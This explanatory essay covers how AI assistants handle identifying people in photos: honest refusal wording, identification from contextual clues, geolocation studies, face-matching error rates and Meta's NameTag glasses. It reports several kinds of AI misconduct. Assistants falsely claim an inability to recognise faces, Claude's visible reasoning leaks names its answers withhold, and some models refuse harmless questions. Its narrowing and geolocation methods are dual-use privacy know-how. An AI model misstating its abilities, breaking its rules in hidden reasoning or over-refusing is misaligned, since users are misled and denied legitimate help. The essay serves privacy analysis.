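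The concern about hints is a good reason to use the same wording about everyone, but that wording doesn't have to be false. The other reasons are weaker. The users most likely to argue with the assistant can already read in OpenAI's system cards that these models recognise faces, so the false wording mainly deceives people who would have accepted a plain refusal. To discourage excessive trust, an assistant can say that such guesses are often wrong, which is true and gives the user a better reason to be careful.

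Falsely claiming to be unable to recognise a face also does practical harm. The blind users who switched off their Wi-Fi when Be My Eyes blocked their photographs were trying to fix what they thought was a fault. Someone told "I can't make out who this is" might likewise take a sharper photograph and ask again. People who want the rule changed need to know that a company chose it. People who believe that chat assistants can't recognise faces may be less careful about the pictures they post, even though another model, or the same one with different instructions, may be able to identify them.

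"Can't" isn't always misleading, because it can refer to permission as well as ability, as when a guard says "I can't let you in". The reply in OpenAI's training example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", fits both meanings. It gives no reason, but unlike "I'm not able to recognise faces", it doesn't make a false claim about the model. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 uses "can't" for permission in a sample refusal about a cartoon character, which Willison quotes: "That's Sonic, so I can't put him on the banner". This reply makes clear that the model has recognised the character but won't draw him. If a user asked who was in a photograph, the same wording would reveal the person's name.

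Both companies' honesty rules weigh against falsely claiming an inability. Anthropic's prompts of July 2024 and 2025 distinguish what Claude can't do from what it won't do, so in the 2024 prompt Anthropic asked Claude to make that distinction in general but blur it for faces. By April 2026 Anthropic was telling Claude to look for a suitable tool before claiming to lack access to something. The same prompt let Claude explain that its apps don't permit work on malicious code, even for legitimate purposes. That explanation honestly describes a refusal rather than an inability, and the same wording would suit photographs.

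In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent models because it more often followed system-prompt instructions to make claims it knew were false. By this standard, Claude would be at fault for following a system prompt that led it to deny it could recognise a face when it could.

OpenAI requires a model to say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions if possible. The requirement is pointless if a model may also say "can't" when it's able to do something but has a rule against it. OpenAI lets its models keep some information confidential, such as the contents of a system message. But if a model denies that a rule exists instead of declining to quote it, the user is left believing something false, rather than just knowing less. OpenAI's models don't yet follow the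 Model Spec fully, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do.

### An accurate and useful refusal

An assistant often can't tell whether it would name someone correctly, so it needs a reply that is true whoever is in the picture. A user might ask about two people at the monument, a singer the model can recognise and a man it can't.

| Reply | True of the singer? | True of the unknown man? | Does it give anything away? |
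| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm not able to recognise faces." | No | No, since the model can recognise some faces | No |
| "I know who this is, but I won't say." | Yes | No | Yes, that the person is probably well known |
| "I can't help with that." | Yes, if "can't" means "am not allowed to" | Yes, in the same sense | No, but the user doesn't learn why |
| "I don't identify people from their faces." | Yes | Yes | No |

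The last reply describes what the assistant does and makes no claim about what it could do. It is as uniform as the "face blind" pretence, so it protects the singer equally well. It also fits in one short sentence. In 2025 Anthropic told Claude not to explain refusals because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". Unlike a lecture on stalking, a short statement of the rule avoids that problem and doesn't suggest that the user is a suspect.

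A full answer to "Who is she?" could read:

> I don't identify people from their faces, so I won't say who she is. She has short grey hair and a long red coat, and she's standing on the lower steps of the monument, looking up at the inscription. If you tell me her name, I'll use it, but I won't check it against the photo.

The description contains only what anyone could see, so it helps the user without hinting at her identity. The final sentence keeps the best part of Anthropic's 2024 instruction, which let users supply a name but not use Claude to check it. It also makes clear to a user who has the wrong name that Claude's use of it is not confirmation.

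If the user then asks whether the assistant could recognise her, it can reply that models like it can sometimes name well-known people from a photograph but also get names wrong, and that it doesn't name anyone this way. It should give the same reply about the unknown man.

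## Identifying people from clues other than the face

Contextual identification means working out who someone is from clues other than their face. A woman photographed at a monument may be wearing a name badge. Even without one, her club shirt, a tattoo, the banner behind her, the man beside her or the street can rule out most other people. A rule against identifying people from their faces does not cover these clues, so an assistant can follow it and still name her.

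Some clues identify a person much more directly than others. For *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024), Samson, Barazani and colleagues collected pictures of things they considered traceable to one individual, including passports, licence plates and tattoos. They criticised an older collection for counting hair colour as private, since hair colour alone identifies nobody. A passport contains the person's name, while a licence plate or tattoo leads to a name only if some record connects the two, such as a vehicle register or an older photograph with a caption.

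Researchers knew that covering the face was weak protection before chat assistants could read photographs. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) tested whether software could recognise people in social media pictures when their heads were obscured. They found that a handful of pictures of each person was enough to threaten their privacy. That software needed examples of the person it was looking for, whereas an assistant with web search can look for information connecting a photograph to a person.

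### How clues narrow the field

Suppose the woman has just finished a charity run and the product has blurred her face. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Clue in the photograph | What it suggests | People who still fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monument | She lives in this town | 80,000 |
| A banner with the name and year of the run | She took part in it | 2,400 |
| Grey hair and build | She is a woman in her sixties | 90 |
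| A shirt with a club's name | She belongs to that running club | 6 |
| The race number of the man beside her | She shares his surname | 1 |

Together, these clues identify her, though none does so alone. The banner leaves 2,400 of the town's 80,000 people, and the club might have 200 members. But each clue rules out most of the people the others leave. Of the 2,400 people who took part in the run, 90 are women in their sixties, six of those women are in the club, and one of the six has the right surname.

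Identifying the woman in the photograph depends as much on web search as on the model's ability to read the picture. With search, the assistant can compare the clues in the photograph with the runners' names and age groups in the published results and the members listed on the club's website. Without it, a model that has never read those pages could only say that she is probably a local runner in her sixties.

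Developers also deliberately teach agents to reason this way. *SkillRubric* (2026), a framework for improving the written guidance given to AI agents, includes a skill for identifying a person when the image alone is not reliable enough. The skill directs the agent to start with the most informative clues, list a few plausible people and rule out any who conflict with the evidence, even the most famous. A historian with an unlabelled photograph would want this kind of help.

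The method can also produce the wrong name. If the woman borrowed the shirt from her sister, the assistant may still find a single candidate, and nothing in the result shows that it is wrong. If each of the last four inferences has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four are right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the chatbot Grok mistook floods in Spain for floods in Venice. Once a model got a photo's location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

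### A pilot with Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026 a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to identify a man in a video. Claude refused, but its visible reasoning, the account of its thinking that users can open, contained a guess based partly on the man's leather jacket. Claude was also searching the web for the video. The user then ran a pilot with five photographs of public figures.

Claude's visible reasoning contained a name in three of the five cases. One photograph showed an actor with distinctive tattoos, and another showed a political commentator speaking at a recognisable conference. Claude withheld both names in its answers. The third photograph showed a YouTuber at an event with a companion and a T-shirt that pointed to a channel. Claude combined these clues and named her in its answer. The other two photographs, of an author in an office and a fitness YouTuber against the sky, offered few clues.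 Claude refused to name either man, and its visible reasoning contained no name.

The user concluded that Claude was following contextual clues and probably not recognising faces. This fits the pattern, but fame could also explain part of it, since the actor may appear in far more captioned pictures than the author. A mention of tattoos in the reasoning also doesn't prove that the tattoos produced the name. James Hays, a computer scientist who studies how models locate photographs, suspects that they recognise a place first and then go "hunting for evidence to support that" (Georgia Tech, 2026). A model could likewise recognise a famous face first and then cite the tattoos as evidence.

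The pilot's author acknowledged that five planned cases prove little, that the tests covered only one model, and that there was no control group. A better experiment would use photographs of the same person with and without the clues. The tests included no private individuals, because the author was uncomfortable having a model identify them. The wording of the requests also varied. In the one case where Claude gave the name in its answer, the user had mentioned a threat to the woman's safety, which the author suspected had made Claude more willing to help.

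Even so, the pilot reveals a practical fault, because a user who can open Claude's reasoning can read the name there even if the final answer withholds it. Claude was also inconsistent about whether it couldn't or wouldn't recognise faces. Anthropic's rule against naming people in images applies whether the name comes from a face or a T-shirt, and Claude did not follow it in its searches and reasoning in these tests.

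### What models infer from rooms and documents

A photograph can reveal facts about someone who isn't in it. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected pictures that people had posted on Reddit under pseudonyms, such as a dormitory room or a kitchen. They labeled each picture with whatever they could infer about the person who posted it, including sex, age, income, education and place of residence, and dropped any label that the person's recent comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, about 90% of them from pictures that showed no part of a person.

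GPT-4V, the best of the seven models, inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly. Its accuracy was 88.9% for images that showed part of a person and 76.4% for images that showed nobody. In one example, it inferred from a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall that the resident was probably from Wisconsin.

These figures overstate what a model could learn from an ordinary photograph, because the test covered only facts that a human investigator had already inferred. The scoring was also fairly lenient. GPT-4V got the place of residence right 87.0% of the time when naming the country was enough, but 58.4% when the answer had to be as precise as the label.

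The researchers took about 40 hours to label the pictures, work worth $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12. This difference matters because many people's privacy online depends on nobody spending an hour studying photographs of their home.

Refusal training gave little protection against these inferences. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, refused 54.5% of direct questions but only 1.2% when the researchers presented the task as a game. The results are old, but they show how much the wording of a request can change the refusal rate, even when the photograph and the information sought stay the same.

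Later research examined whether models could also connect separate facts to one person. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 40 people and gave each one ten images and a written profile. The full benchmark has 1,119 images, 36 kinds of private information and nine tasks in English and Chinese. Four tasks test whether a model notices or extracts private details, and the other five test whether it can link them, for example by deciding that a medical document and a travel record belong to the same person.

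The researchers tested over 50 models. On the linking tasks, a higher score means a model revealed more, and both refusals and wrong answers lower the score.

| Model | Score on all linking questions | Score when it answered | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

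When GPT-5 answered, it connected the facts about as well as the other models, so its low overall score came mainly from refusals. It may have refused the harder questions, in which case its score of 0.91 on the ones it answered overestimates its ability on the full set. Its refusal rate rose from 30% at the lowest reasoning setting to 68% at the highest. More reasoning can thus help a model detect that a harmless-looking question is about someone's identity.

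The researchers built links into this benchmark's profiles that are more consistent than those in real life, and some of them rely on names and faces. The scores therefore do not measure how often a model could identify a stranger from clothing alone.

### How precisely a model can locate a photograph

The place where someone took a photograph is often the most useful clue, because it narrows the candidates from everyone in the world to the people who live, work or pass nearby. Alan Ritter's team at Georgia Tech found that GPT-4V could do much more than recognise cities and famous monuments, although Ritter says OpenAI maintained otherwise when it released the model. In the team's later comparison on images from the geography game GeoGuessr, the best model was right 90% of the time and a team of expert players 96%.

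Images in geolocation games come from public roads, but the photographs that raise privacy concerns often show a home or a face. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California that imitated social media posts, including staged selfies, house fronts and reflections in car bodies. GPT-5's median error in locating the photographs was 4.35 km, compared with 37 km for 268 people without expertise who could search the internet. GPT-5 placed 17.4% of all the photographs within 1,850 feet of the correct location, the distance California law uses to define precise location, compared with 6.0% for the people.

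A circle with a radius of 1,850 feet covers about one square kilometre, which in a city might contain several thousand residents. Knowing this area does not identify anyone by itself, but a visible house number or an unusual porch might then be enough to find the address.

Some models gave few answers that the researchers could check. GPT-4o gave an address for only 13% of the photographs, with a median error of 0.4 km. It probably answered mostly the easy ones, so its small error does not mean it is better than GPT-5.

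Luo and colleagues included reflections because a stalker had used one in a Japanese singer's eyes to help find her home. The models did worst on these pictures, placing only 3.5% of them within 1,850 feet of their true location. Blurring the most informative details gave limited protection, because the models could use others, such as vegetation, architecture and rubbish bins.

The newest figures come from two studies published in late 2026. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), the median location error was 9.24 km for Gemini 3 Flash and 28.86 km for GPT-5-mini. Their average errors were much larger, 521 km and 1,321 km, because a few guesses were on the wrong side of a continent or an ocean. In *Where or Who?* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two newer models on 4,536 photographs from Flickr.

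| Distance from the true location | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 100 m | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Within 1 km | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Within 25 km | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Within 200 km | 54.9% | 40.3% |

The prompt required a best guess, and refusals counted as misses. The results depend heavily on the kind of photograph. On street-level pictures, the same models placed only about 7% and 6% within 1 km. Those figures are inflated, because 274 of the 5,000 pictures had coordinates printed on them. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) had found a similar contrast, with 61% accuracy on images like those on social media and poor results on generic street views.

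Jiang and colleagues also found that specialised location systems had been helped by an unintended clue, the photographer's identity. In four of the five tests they examined, most of the pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the systems' reference data. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the data for the Flickr test, the share of test pictures that the best specialised system located to within 1 km fell from 33% to 12%. Removing the same number of pictures almost entirely at random lowered it only to 25%. Without this help, both general models did better than every specialised system.

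The finding means that general assistants pose a greater privacy risk than the old rankings suggested, at least for people whose pictures are in no reference collection. It also shows that a photograph can contain traces of who took it, such as signs of the camera used and the photographer's habits, even if nobody appears in it.

If one company limits its assistant, people can still use other models to work out where a photograph was taken. The Decoder describes GeoVista, a freely available model that does this by zooming in on details and searching the web.

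### Face-based and outcome-based rules

A company can forbid its AI assistant from naming people based on their faces, or from naming them by any means in certain circumstances. Three cases show where such rules differ.

- A local newspaper's photograph has a caption that names a volunteer, and the user asks who she is.
- A footballer at a televised match has his back to the camera, so that only his club's colours and the number 10 are visible.
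- A user has photographed a woman sitting opposite on a train. She is wearing a lanyard with her employer's logo and carrying a bag from a conference.

The assistant should name the volunteer, whom the newspaper has already named in the same image, and the footballer, who is playing in front of the cameras. It should not name the woman on the train, who has not agreed to be identified and may not know that someone photographed her.

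| Rule | Caption | Jersey number | Stranger on a train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never name anyone from their face | Allows the name, rightly | Allows the name, rightly | Allows the name, wrongly, if the logo and a search reveal it |
| Never name a private person | Blocks the name, wrongly | Allows the name, rightly | Blocks the name, rightly |
| Judge by purpose and setting | Allows the name, rightly | Allows the name, rightly | Blocks the name, rightly, unless a false story persuades the model |

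The face-based rule is the easiest to state but the least connected to the harm. The woman on the train loses the same anonymity whether the assistant recognises her face or finds her through the conference's list of speakers. The rule also blocks some harmless answers. It stops the assistant from naming the footballer when he faces the camera in a plain tracksuit for a televised interview, although he is still just as public a figure.

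A ban on naming private people protects a woman photographed on a train, however the assistant might have found her name. Taken literally, though, it also stops the assistant from reading out a volunteer's name from a caption, which a blind user may need. The model must also know who is private, and a shirt doesn't reliably show this, since a boy on a school team can wear the same number 10 as a professional and a fan can wear the professional's own shirt. The ban also doesn't protect the woman on the train if she is a well-known actress.

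Judging by purpose and setting handles more of these cases correctly, because the assistant can treat the actress on a train differently from the actress on a stage. The Claude pilot proposed a version of this rule, under which the assistant would refuse to search for someone's identity if the picture didn't show a public setting or the request suggested surveillance or harassment, but could help with a picture from a public event.

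The weakness is that the assistant learns the purpose only from the user. A man who wants to follow the woman from the train can write that she dropped her wallet. An honest user can also sound suspicious by accident, for instance by writing "I need to find this guy" about the footballer.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) avoids this problem for questions about place by judging how sensitive the picture is, however the request is worded. Depending on the picture, the right answer may be an exact site, a country or city, or, if any location is given at all, only a region larger than a country. Saying too much and saying too little both count as errors. Names are harder to grade this way because even a partial answer, such as the woman's job title and employer, may identify her.

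A rule based on setting works only if the model can judge the setting, and small models have done this badly. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists visual privacy risks, based largely on privacy law, including biometric data, children's images, identity documents, location clues and people in the background. The researchers asked five open models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, which of these risks appeared in pictures from three existing collections. The best model scored about 26 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed risks and false alarms.

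The models had particular trouble with people in the background. On the largest collection, the best model flagged 92% of the pictures that contained them, but only one in ten of its flags was correct. It often could not tell a bystander from the main subject. Larger models may do much better, and training can help with simpler cases. Samson and colleagues found that a small model could detect private items such as passports and faces fairly reliably after training on about 100 images. It is harder to judge whether someone in a photo, such as a woman on a train, expects to remain anonymous.

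The best of these options is an outcome-based rule that relies mainly on what the picture shows. The assistant would read out a name that a caption or badge displays beside the person, provided the setting is public, and would name people in their public roles. It would not combine clues or run searches to name anyone else. A stated purpose could make the assistant more cautious but could not make it give a name it would otherwise withhold, because a user can invent a good reason much more easily than the assistant can check it. Someone who really did find the woman's wallet would lose little, since the train company can return it.

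Such a rule has to apply before the assistant writes its answer. If the assistant is allowed to search for the conference's speakers and compare their portraits with the woman on the train, her name can appear in the search results or the visible reasoning even if the answer leaves it out. This rule too would mainly stop casual users, because the assistant can still describe her lanyard and a determined user can search for the logo.

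## Recognising people the user already knows: photo libraries and smart glasses

A rule against naming private people also stops an assistant from naming the user's own family. Suppose the woman at the monument is the user's aunt Ruth. Telling the user her name would not reduce her anonymity, but an assistant that receives only the photograph can't know that she is his aunt.

Some products get around this by naming only the people whose faces the user has enrolled.

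### From a named face to a match

To enrol Ruth, the user chooses a clear picture of her and types her name, and the software stores the name with a template of her face. The software then compares the template of each face in a new photograph with every stored template, and shows the best match's name only if its similarity score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a photo of Ruth facing the camera scores 0.91 against her template, a photo of her half turned away scores 0.74, and a photo of a stranger who looks like her scores 0.78. With a threshold of 0.8, the software misses Ruth in the second photo but leaves the stranger unnamed. If the threshold is lowered to 0.7, it recognises Ruth in both of her photos but also labels the stranger as Ruth.

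Naming the stranger is a false match. The false-match rate, *f*, is the share of comparisons between two different people in which the score reaches the threshold. A stranger avoids a false match with one stored face with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the stranger avoids a false match with all *N* stored faces with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

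1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The table uses a false-match rate of 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

| Stored faces | Chance that a stranger matches at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Software that is reliable for a private album can thus be useless for searching the public. In a gallery of a million people, a stranger who isn't enrolled would falsely match about ten of them on average. To bring the chance of a false match back down to 1%, the company would need a false-match rate of about one in 100 million. That requires a stricter threshold, so the software would miss more people who are in the gallery.

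Real comparisons aren't independent. A family album is a hard case because relatives look alike, so Ruth's sister is much more likely than a random stranger to match Ruth's template.

The formula also covers only one unknown face. If someone enrols 100 friends in their camera glasses and passes 2,000 strangers in a day, the glasses make 200,000 comparisons, which at the same rate produce two false matches on average. If the wearer also meets two of those friends, about half the names the glasses give that day are wrong.

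### How photo libraries group faces

Google Photos, Google's app for storing and searching pictures, sorts faces before anyone has named them. According to Google's *Face Groups retention policy*, the software first detects whether a photo has a face in it. If the user has switched on a feature called Face Groups, it then creates face templates, which Google calls "face models", estimates which images show the same face, and groups photos with very similar faces. The user can give the group a name or nickname and remove any misplaced photos.

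Because the user adds the name last, the software has to compute templates for the strangers behind Ruth as well as for Ruth. Turning the feature off deletes the groups, face models and labels, according to Google's *Set up & manage your face groups*. Google doesn't offer the feature in every region. Where it does, only the account holder can change the setting, so Ruth can't use it to remove herself from her nephew's library.

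Android Authority's *Google confirms Photos can now "facially" recognize you from behind* (2023) reported that Google Photos had begun to tag people with their backs to the camera. Google confirmed that the app was using clothing and other visual cues, as well as faces, to group people across photos taken around the same time. If Ruth wore her red coat all afternoon, the app could add a picture of her back to her group. This is contextual identification, but it only adds pictures to a group that already exists in the user's library.

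Apple's Photos app also groups faces on the user's own device. Storing the face templates there limits who can access them, but the software still has to analyse strangers' faces.

Google lets its assistants use the names that users give to people in their photos. Ask Photos, a chat feature inside Google Photos, prompts users to label the people in their pictures and optionally to add a relationship such as "Mom" or "Friend", according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. When Google widened access in the United States in 2025, only users with Face Groups switched on were eligible, Android Authority reported. Someone who connects Google Photos to the separate Gemini app can type "Find my photos of Alex". The Gemini app can't add names, so such searches work only as well as the user's labelling, as Digital Camera World noted. Users can also ask for edits by name.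 In Google's example, the app removes Riley's sunglasses and makes Engel smile, using other pictures from the user's private face groups.

These features take names from labels the user typed, so a company can let its assistant look up labelled relatives but still forbid it to name strangers.

Labelling someone can also expose them to more than being searched for by name. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains that the software may infer things about people, such as the age and locations of the user's "top face groups". OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse questions about a stranger's age, but Google's software may estimate Ruth's age without being asked, because her nephew photographs her often. The estimate is less likely to harm her when only he can see it, but he, not Ruth, agreed to it.

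### Introducing a person to a chat assistant

A user can also enrol someone for one conversation by uploading a picture and writing "This is Ruth". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MMPB*, a benchmark for how well vision-language models adapt to individual users. They introduced 111 people, animals, objects and characters to 23 models, using either two reference pictures or a one-sentence description, then asked over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about new pictures. Some questions asked whether the person was present, partly to test whether a model would correctly say no. Others asked what the person was wearing, or which activity in the picture the person would enjoy, given a list of likes and dislikes.

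The researchers replaced every name with a meaningless placeholder, so a model couldn't rely on what it knew about the name. A human who took the test scored 92.1%. The table gives average scores for questions asked straight after the introduction. The "closed" models are versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose companies keep the weights private.

| Subject of the question | Open models | Closed models |
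| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising a person | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Recognising an animal | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Recognising an object | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Recognising a character | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| A person's preferences | 52.8% | 37.0% |

The closed models did better than the open ones with pets and objects but worse with people, as one would expect if they sometimes refused to recognise a person. Kim and colleagues looked for refusals by counting answers that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". When the researchers introduced people with pictures, the model with the most such answers gave them to up to 2,237 of 7,501 questions about people, or about 30%. Every closed model except Gemini gave such answers, as did one open model, InternVL2.5-78B.

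Some of those refusals protected nobody. If a user has just told the assistant that Ruth likes hiking and hates crowds, the assistant reveals nothing new about her by saying which of four outings would suit her. GPT-4o and Claude also evaded questions like this.

The count is rough. The researchers treated "Unknown" as an evasion, though a model that couldn't tell might honestly give that answer. They may also have missed some evasions, because they left out replies that only described what was visible, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more often than its predecessor.

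Kim and colleagues conclude that the closed models treat questions about identity as a privacy matter. The gap between people and pets is better evidence for this than a model's explanation of its own refusal, which may be plausible but have nothing to do with why it refused. The gap is still not conclusive. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, the closed models were behind in every category, including pets and objects, so refusals can't explain all of their low scores. Most of the people in the test came from film stills, so a model may have refused because it recognised a famous actor, and it might treat a picture of someone's aunt differently. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse less.

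Besides refusals, another problem was that models made poor use of reference pictures. In a separate comparison of six open models, the average recognition score was 73.3% with five reference pictures and 77.1% with a single sentence describing the subject. This weakness is a reason for a product to use a dedicated face recognition system and pass only the name to the assistant.

Companies also have a reason to keep refusing, because a stalker could introduce a stranger in the same way and then search for her in photos of crowds.

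### Meta's NameTag

Meta sells Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses that work with a phone app called Meta AI. In 2026 journalists found that the company had been preparing to add face recognition to the glasses.

Facebook used to recognise people in photographs automatically, but in 2021 Meta ended face recognition on all its platforms, citing "growing concerns about the use of this technology as a whole". A letter to Meta from three US senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), quotes that statement alongside an internal memo reported by the New York Times in February 2026. The memo reportedly recommended launching face recognition on Meta's smart glasses "during a dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy with other concerns.

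The leaked plans called the feature NameTag. Meta had considered two versions, according to *Meta vs. privacy*, an account of the leak by the security company Kaspersky. One would recognise only the wearer's existing contacts on Meta's services. The other could identify anyone with a public profile on those services. By the false-match formula, the second version would be far more likely to produce a false match, since it might search hundreds of millions of faces rather than a few hundred.

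On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that parts of the system were already on people's phones, and Horne (2026) summarises the findings in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The Meta AI app, downloaded more than 50 million times, had contained three AI models for face recognition since as early as January. One detected faces, another cropped them, and the third turned them into faceprints (face templates) to compare with those stored on the phone. If Meta switched the feature on, the glasses would apparently alert the wearer to a match. A May version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

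Meta replied that the code was "merely evidence" that it was exploring such features. It said it had shipped nothing to consumers, had made no final decision, and was "not building a central face database". The models were already in an app that consumers had installed, so the claim that nothing had shipped is true only if "shipped" means "switched on".

The claim about the database is also incomplete. The faceprints would be stored on each user's phone, but the code allowed Meta to update that collection, according to WIRED's findings quoted in AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. If Meta can add faces remotely, the wearer isn't the only one who decides whom the glasses recognise. The code doesn't show whether Meta intended to add faces.

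Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report but denied that the two were related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited the removal to public outcry (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *VICTORY*). The speed of the removal makes the foundation's explanation more plausible than Meta's denial.

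In July, after the removal, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed in an interview that the company was still considering face recognition for the glasses, Social Media Today reported. He had called WIRED's article "incredibly misleading" weeks earlier. Bosworth described a system that would recognise only people the wearer had met in person and keep their data encrypted on the wearer's device.

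In September, two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, filed a proposed class action over NameTag, which Meta had not yet released. They allege that Meta illegally used children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram for its face recognition software and to train AI models that generate images. They are seeking the damages per violation that the Illinois biometric law sets. Meta called the suit "without merit".

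On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into how Meta's glasses affect the privacy of users and bystanders. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the inquiry mainly concerns what the glasses record and how Meta uses the recordings, after cases in which men secretly filmed women they were harassing. The senators gave Meta until 25 November to respond (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Meta had already said in August that the glasses would no longer record when the wearer covers the light that warns bystanders, and in September it announced glasses without a camera. These changes make secret filming harder, but they wouldn't protect a bystander from face recognition on glasses with a camera.

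### The case for recognising friends

A blind person has to wait for friends to speak before recognising them. Bosworth said that blind users' most common request was to know who was in the room, and that they wanted this only for "people I know". He said that a veterans' group working with people who had brain injuries had made a similar request, because some of its members struggle to remember who they are talking to and how they know them. The feature would also help people with face blindness and anyone who has forgotten an acquaintance's name.

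Bosworth has a product to sell, so his account of what users want is not neutral evidence, but it is consistent with the Be My Eyes testers' argument about equal access. The senators who oppose Meta's plan also accept that face recognition may offer "real benefits for blind and visually impaired users".

Recognising friends also avoids much of the argument from consent, because someone the wearer already knows has no anonymity to lose.

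### The case against

Opponents object mostly to how wearers could use the glasses on people who aren't their friends. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to stop the feature from reaching the market, calling it a "grave risk to privacy, safety, and civil liberties". In their March letter, the senators argue that a wearer could scan thousands of faces in a day, and that linking those faces to names would help stalkers and make covert surveillance seem normal.

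These objections are much stronger against searching public profiles than against matching faces to a list of friends, but the same glasses could do both. In 2024 two Harvard students modified a pair of Meta's glasses to look up strangers' faces and collect information about them from the web. According to WBUR (2025), a young man approached Kashif Hoda at a train station, said he recognised him and mentioned his work. Hoda found out how the man had recognised him only a month later, when the students' video spread online. He could not have told by looking at the glasses whether they could identify only 50 of the wearer's friends or search the whole web.

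A company can also widen the list after people have got used to the feature. Meta's plans included versions for contacts and for public profiles, and expanding from the first to the second would mainly require a larger gallery.

### Whose consent enrolment obtains

The user agrees to enrolment by switching the feature on, but the friend being enrolled agrees only sometimes. Bosworth said the glasses could store someone who had introduced themselves to the wearer, or someone the wearer had pointed out by saying, "this is David, remember this person". In the second case, David may not know he has been enrolled. Even if he introduces himself, he hasn't agreed to let the glasses store a face template. The senators asked how Meta would verify the consent of everyone in a user's collection of faces. Meta could ask David to approve the enrolment on his own phone, which would also make it harder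 for a stalker to enrol someone.

Passers-by can't receive such a request. To find out that a woman on the street isn't David, the software has to detect her face, crop it, compute a template and compare it with the stored ones. It processes her face the same way it processes David's, except that it doesn't give a name. It also can't skip people who would object, because it would have to recognise them first.

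If the phone immediately deletes a stranger's face template, she loses very little. She stays anonymous, and a wearer looking for a friend in a crowd would glance at every face even without the software. The law may be stricter. Illinois requires a company to get consent before it collects face geometry, although the court in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* rejected a claim over templates that could not identify anyone.

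However, Constantin reported that NameTag's code would have stored unrecognised faces on the phone. Meta may have intended this to let users name someone after meeting them. But the stored faces could also show that the same unnamed woman was on the 8:15 train every morning this week, which is considerably worse for her than a comparison that leaves no record.

A more careful design would scan only when the wearer asks, and would delete every face that doesn't match. If the wearer in the earlier example asked about 20 strangers a day instead of scanning 2,000, false matches would fall from two a day to about one every 50 days. When a blind user asked who was in the room, the glasses would still scan everyone in it, but not everyone the user passed on the way there. Friends could avoid face recognition altogether by having their phones broadcast their names to each other at close range. No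 strangers would be scanned, but a blind user still wouldn't know which of the people in front of him is David.

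## How products differ and how their rules have changed

Assistants without a list of the user's friends differ most in how they treat famous people. Given the same photograph of Barack Obama, one model named him, another apologised instead of naming him, and a third described the room he was speaking in.

### Six models and four photographs

Max Woolf, a programmer, got these three responses while building software to label pictures with the names of the people in them. For *LLMs can now identify public figures in images* (Woolf, 2025), published in July, he sent four photographs to six models. He used OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, so that he could write the system prompt himself. His prompt, the same for every model, asked for only the names of all notable people in the picture, from left to right.

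The first photograph showed Obama during his 2008 campaign. The second was Woolf's own profile picture, which he had used on social media since 2018 and which comes up in an image search for his name. The third showed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, walking through Prague with his wife, Priscilla Chan. The last was a poster for a Fantastic Four film, showing four actors in costume.

| Model | Obama | Woolf | Chan and Zuckerberg | Film poster |
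| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene, no name | Described him, no name | Described the scene, declined to name them | Named the film, declined to name the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | Found nobody notable | Correct | Correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | Found nobody notable | Right names, wrong order | Four wrong names |
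| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | Correct | Replied that it can't identify people | Zuckerberg right, Chan wrong | Five wrong names |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | Found nobody notable | Correct | Gave the characters' names |

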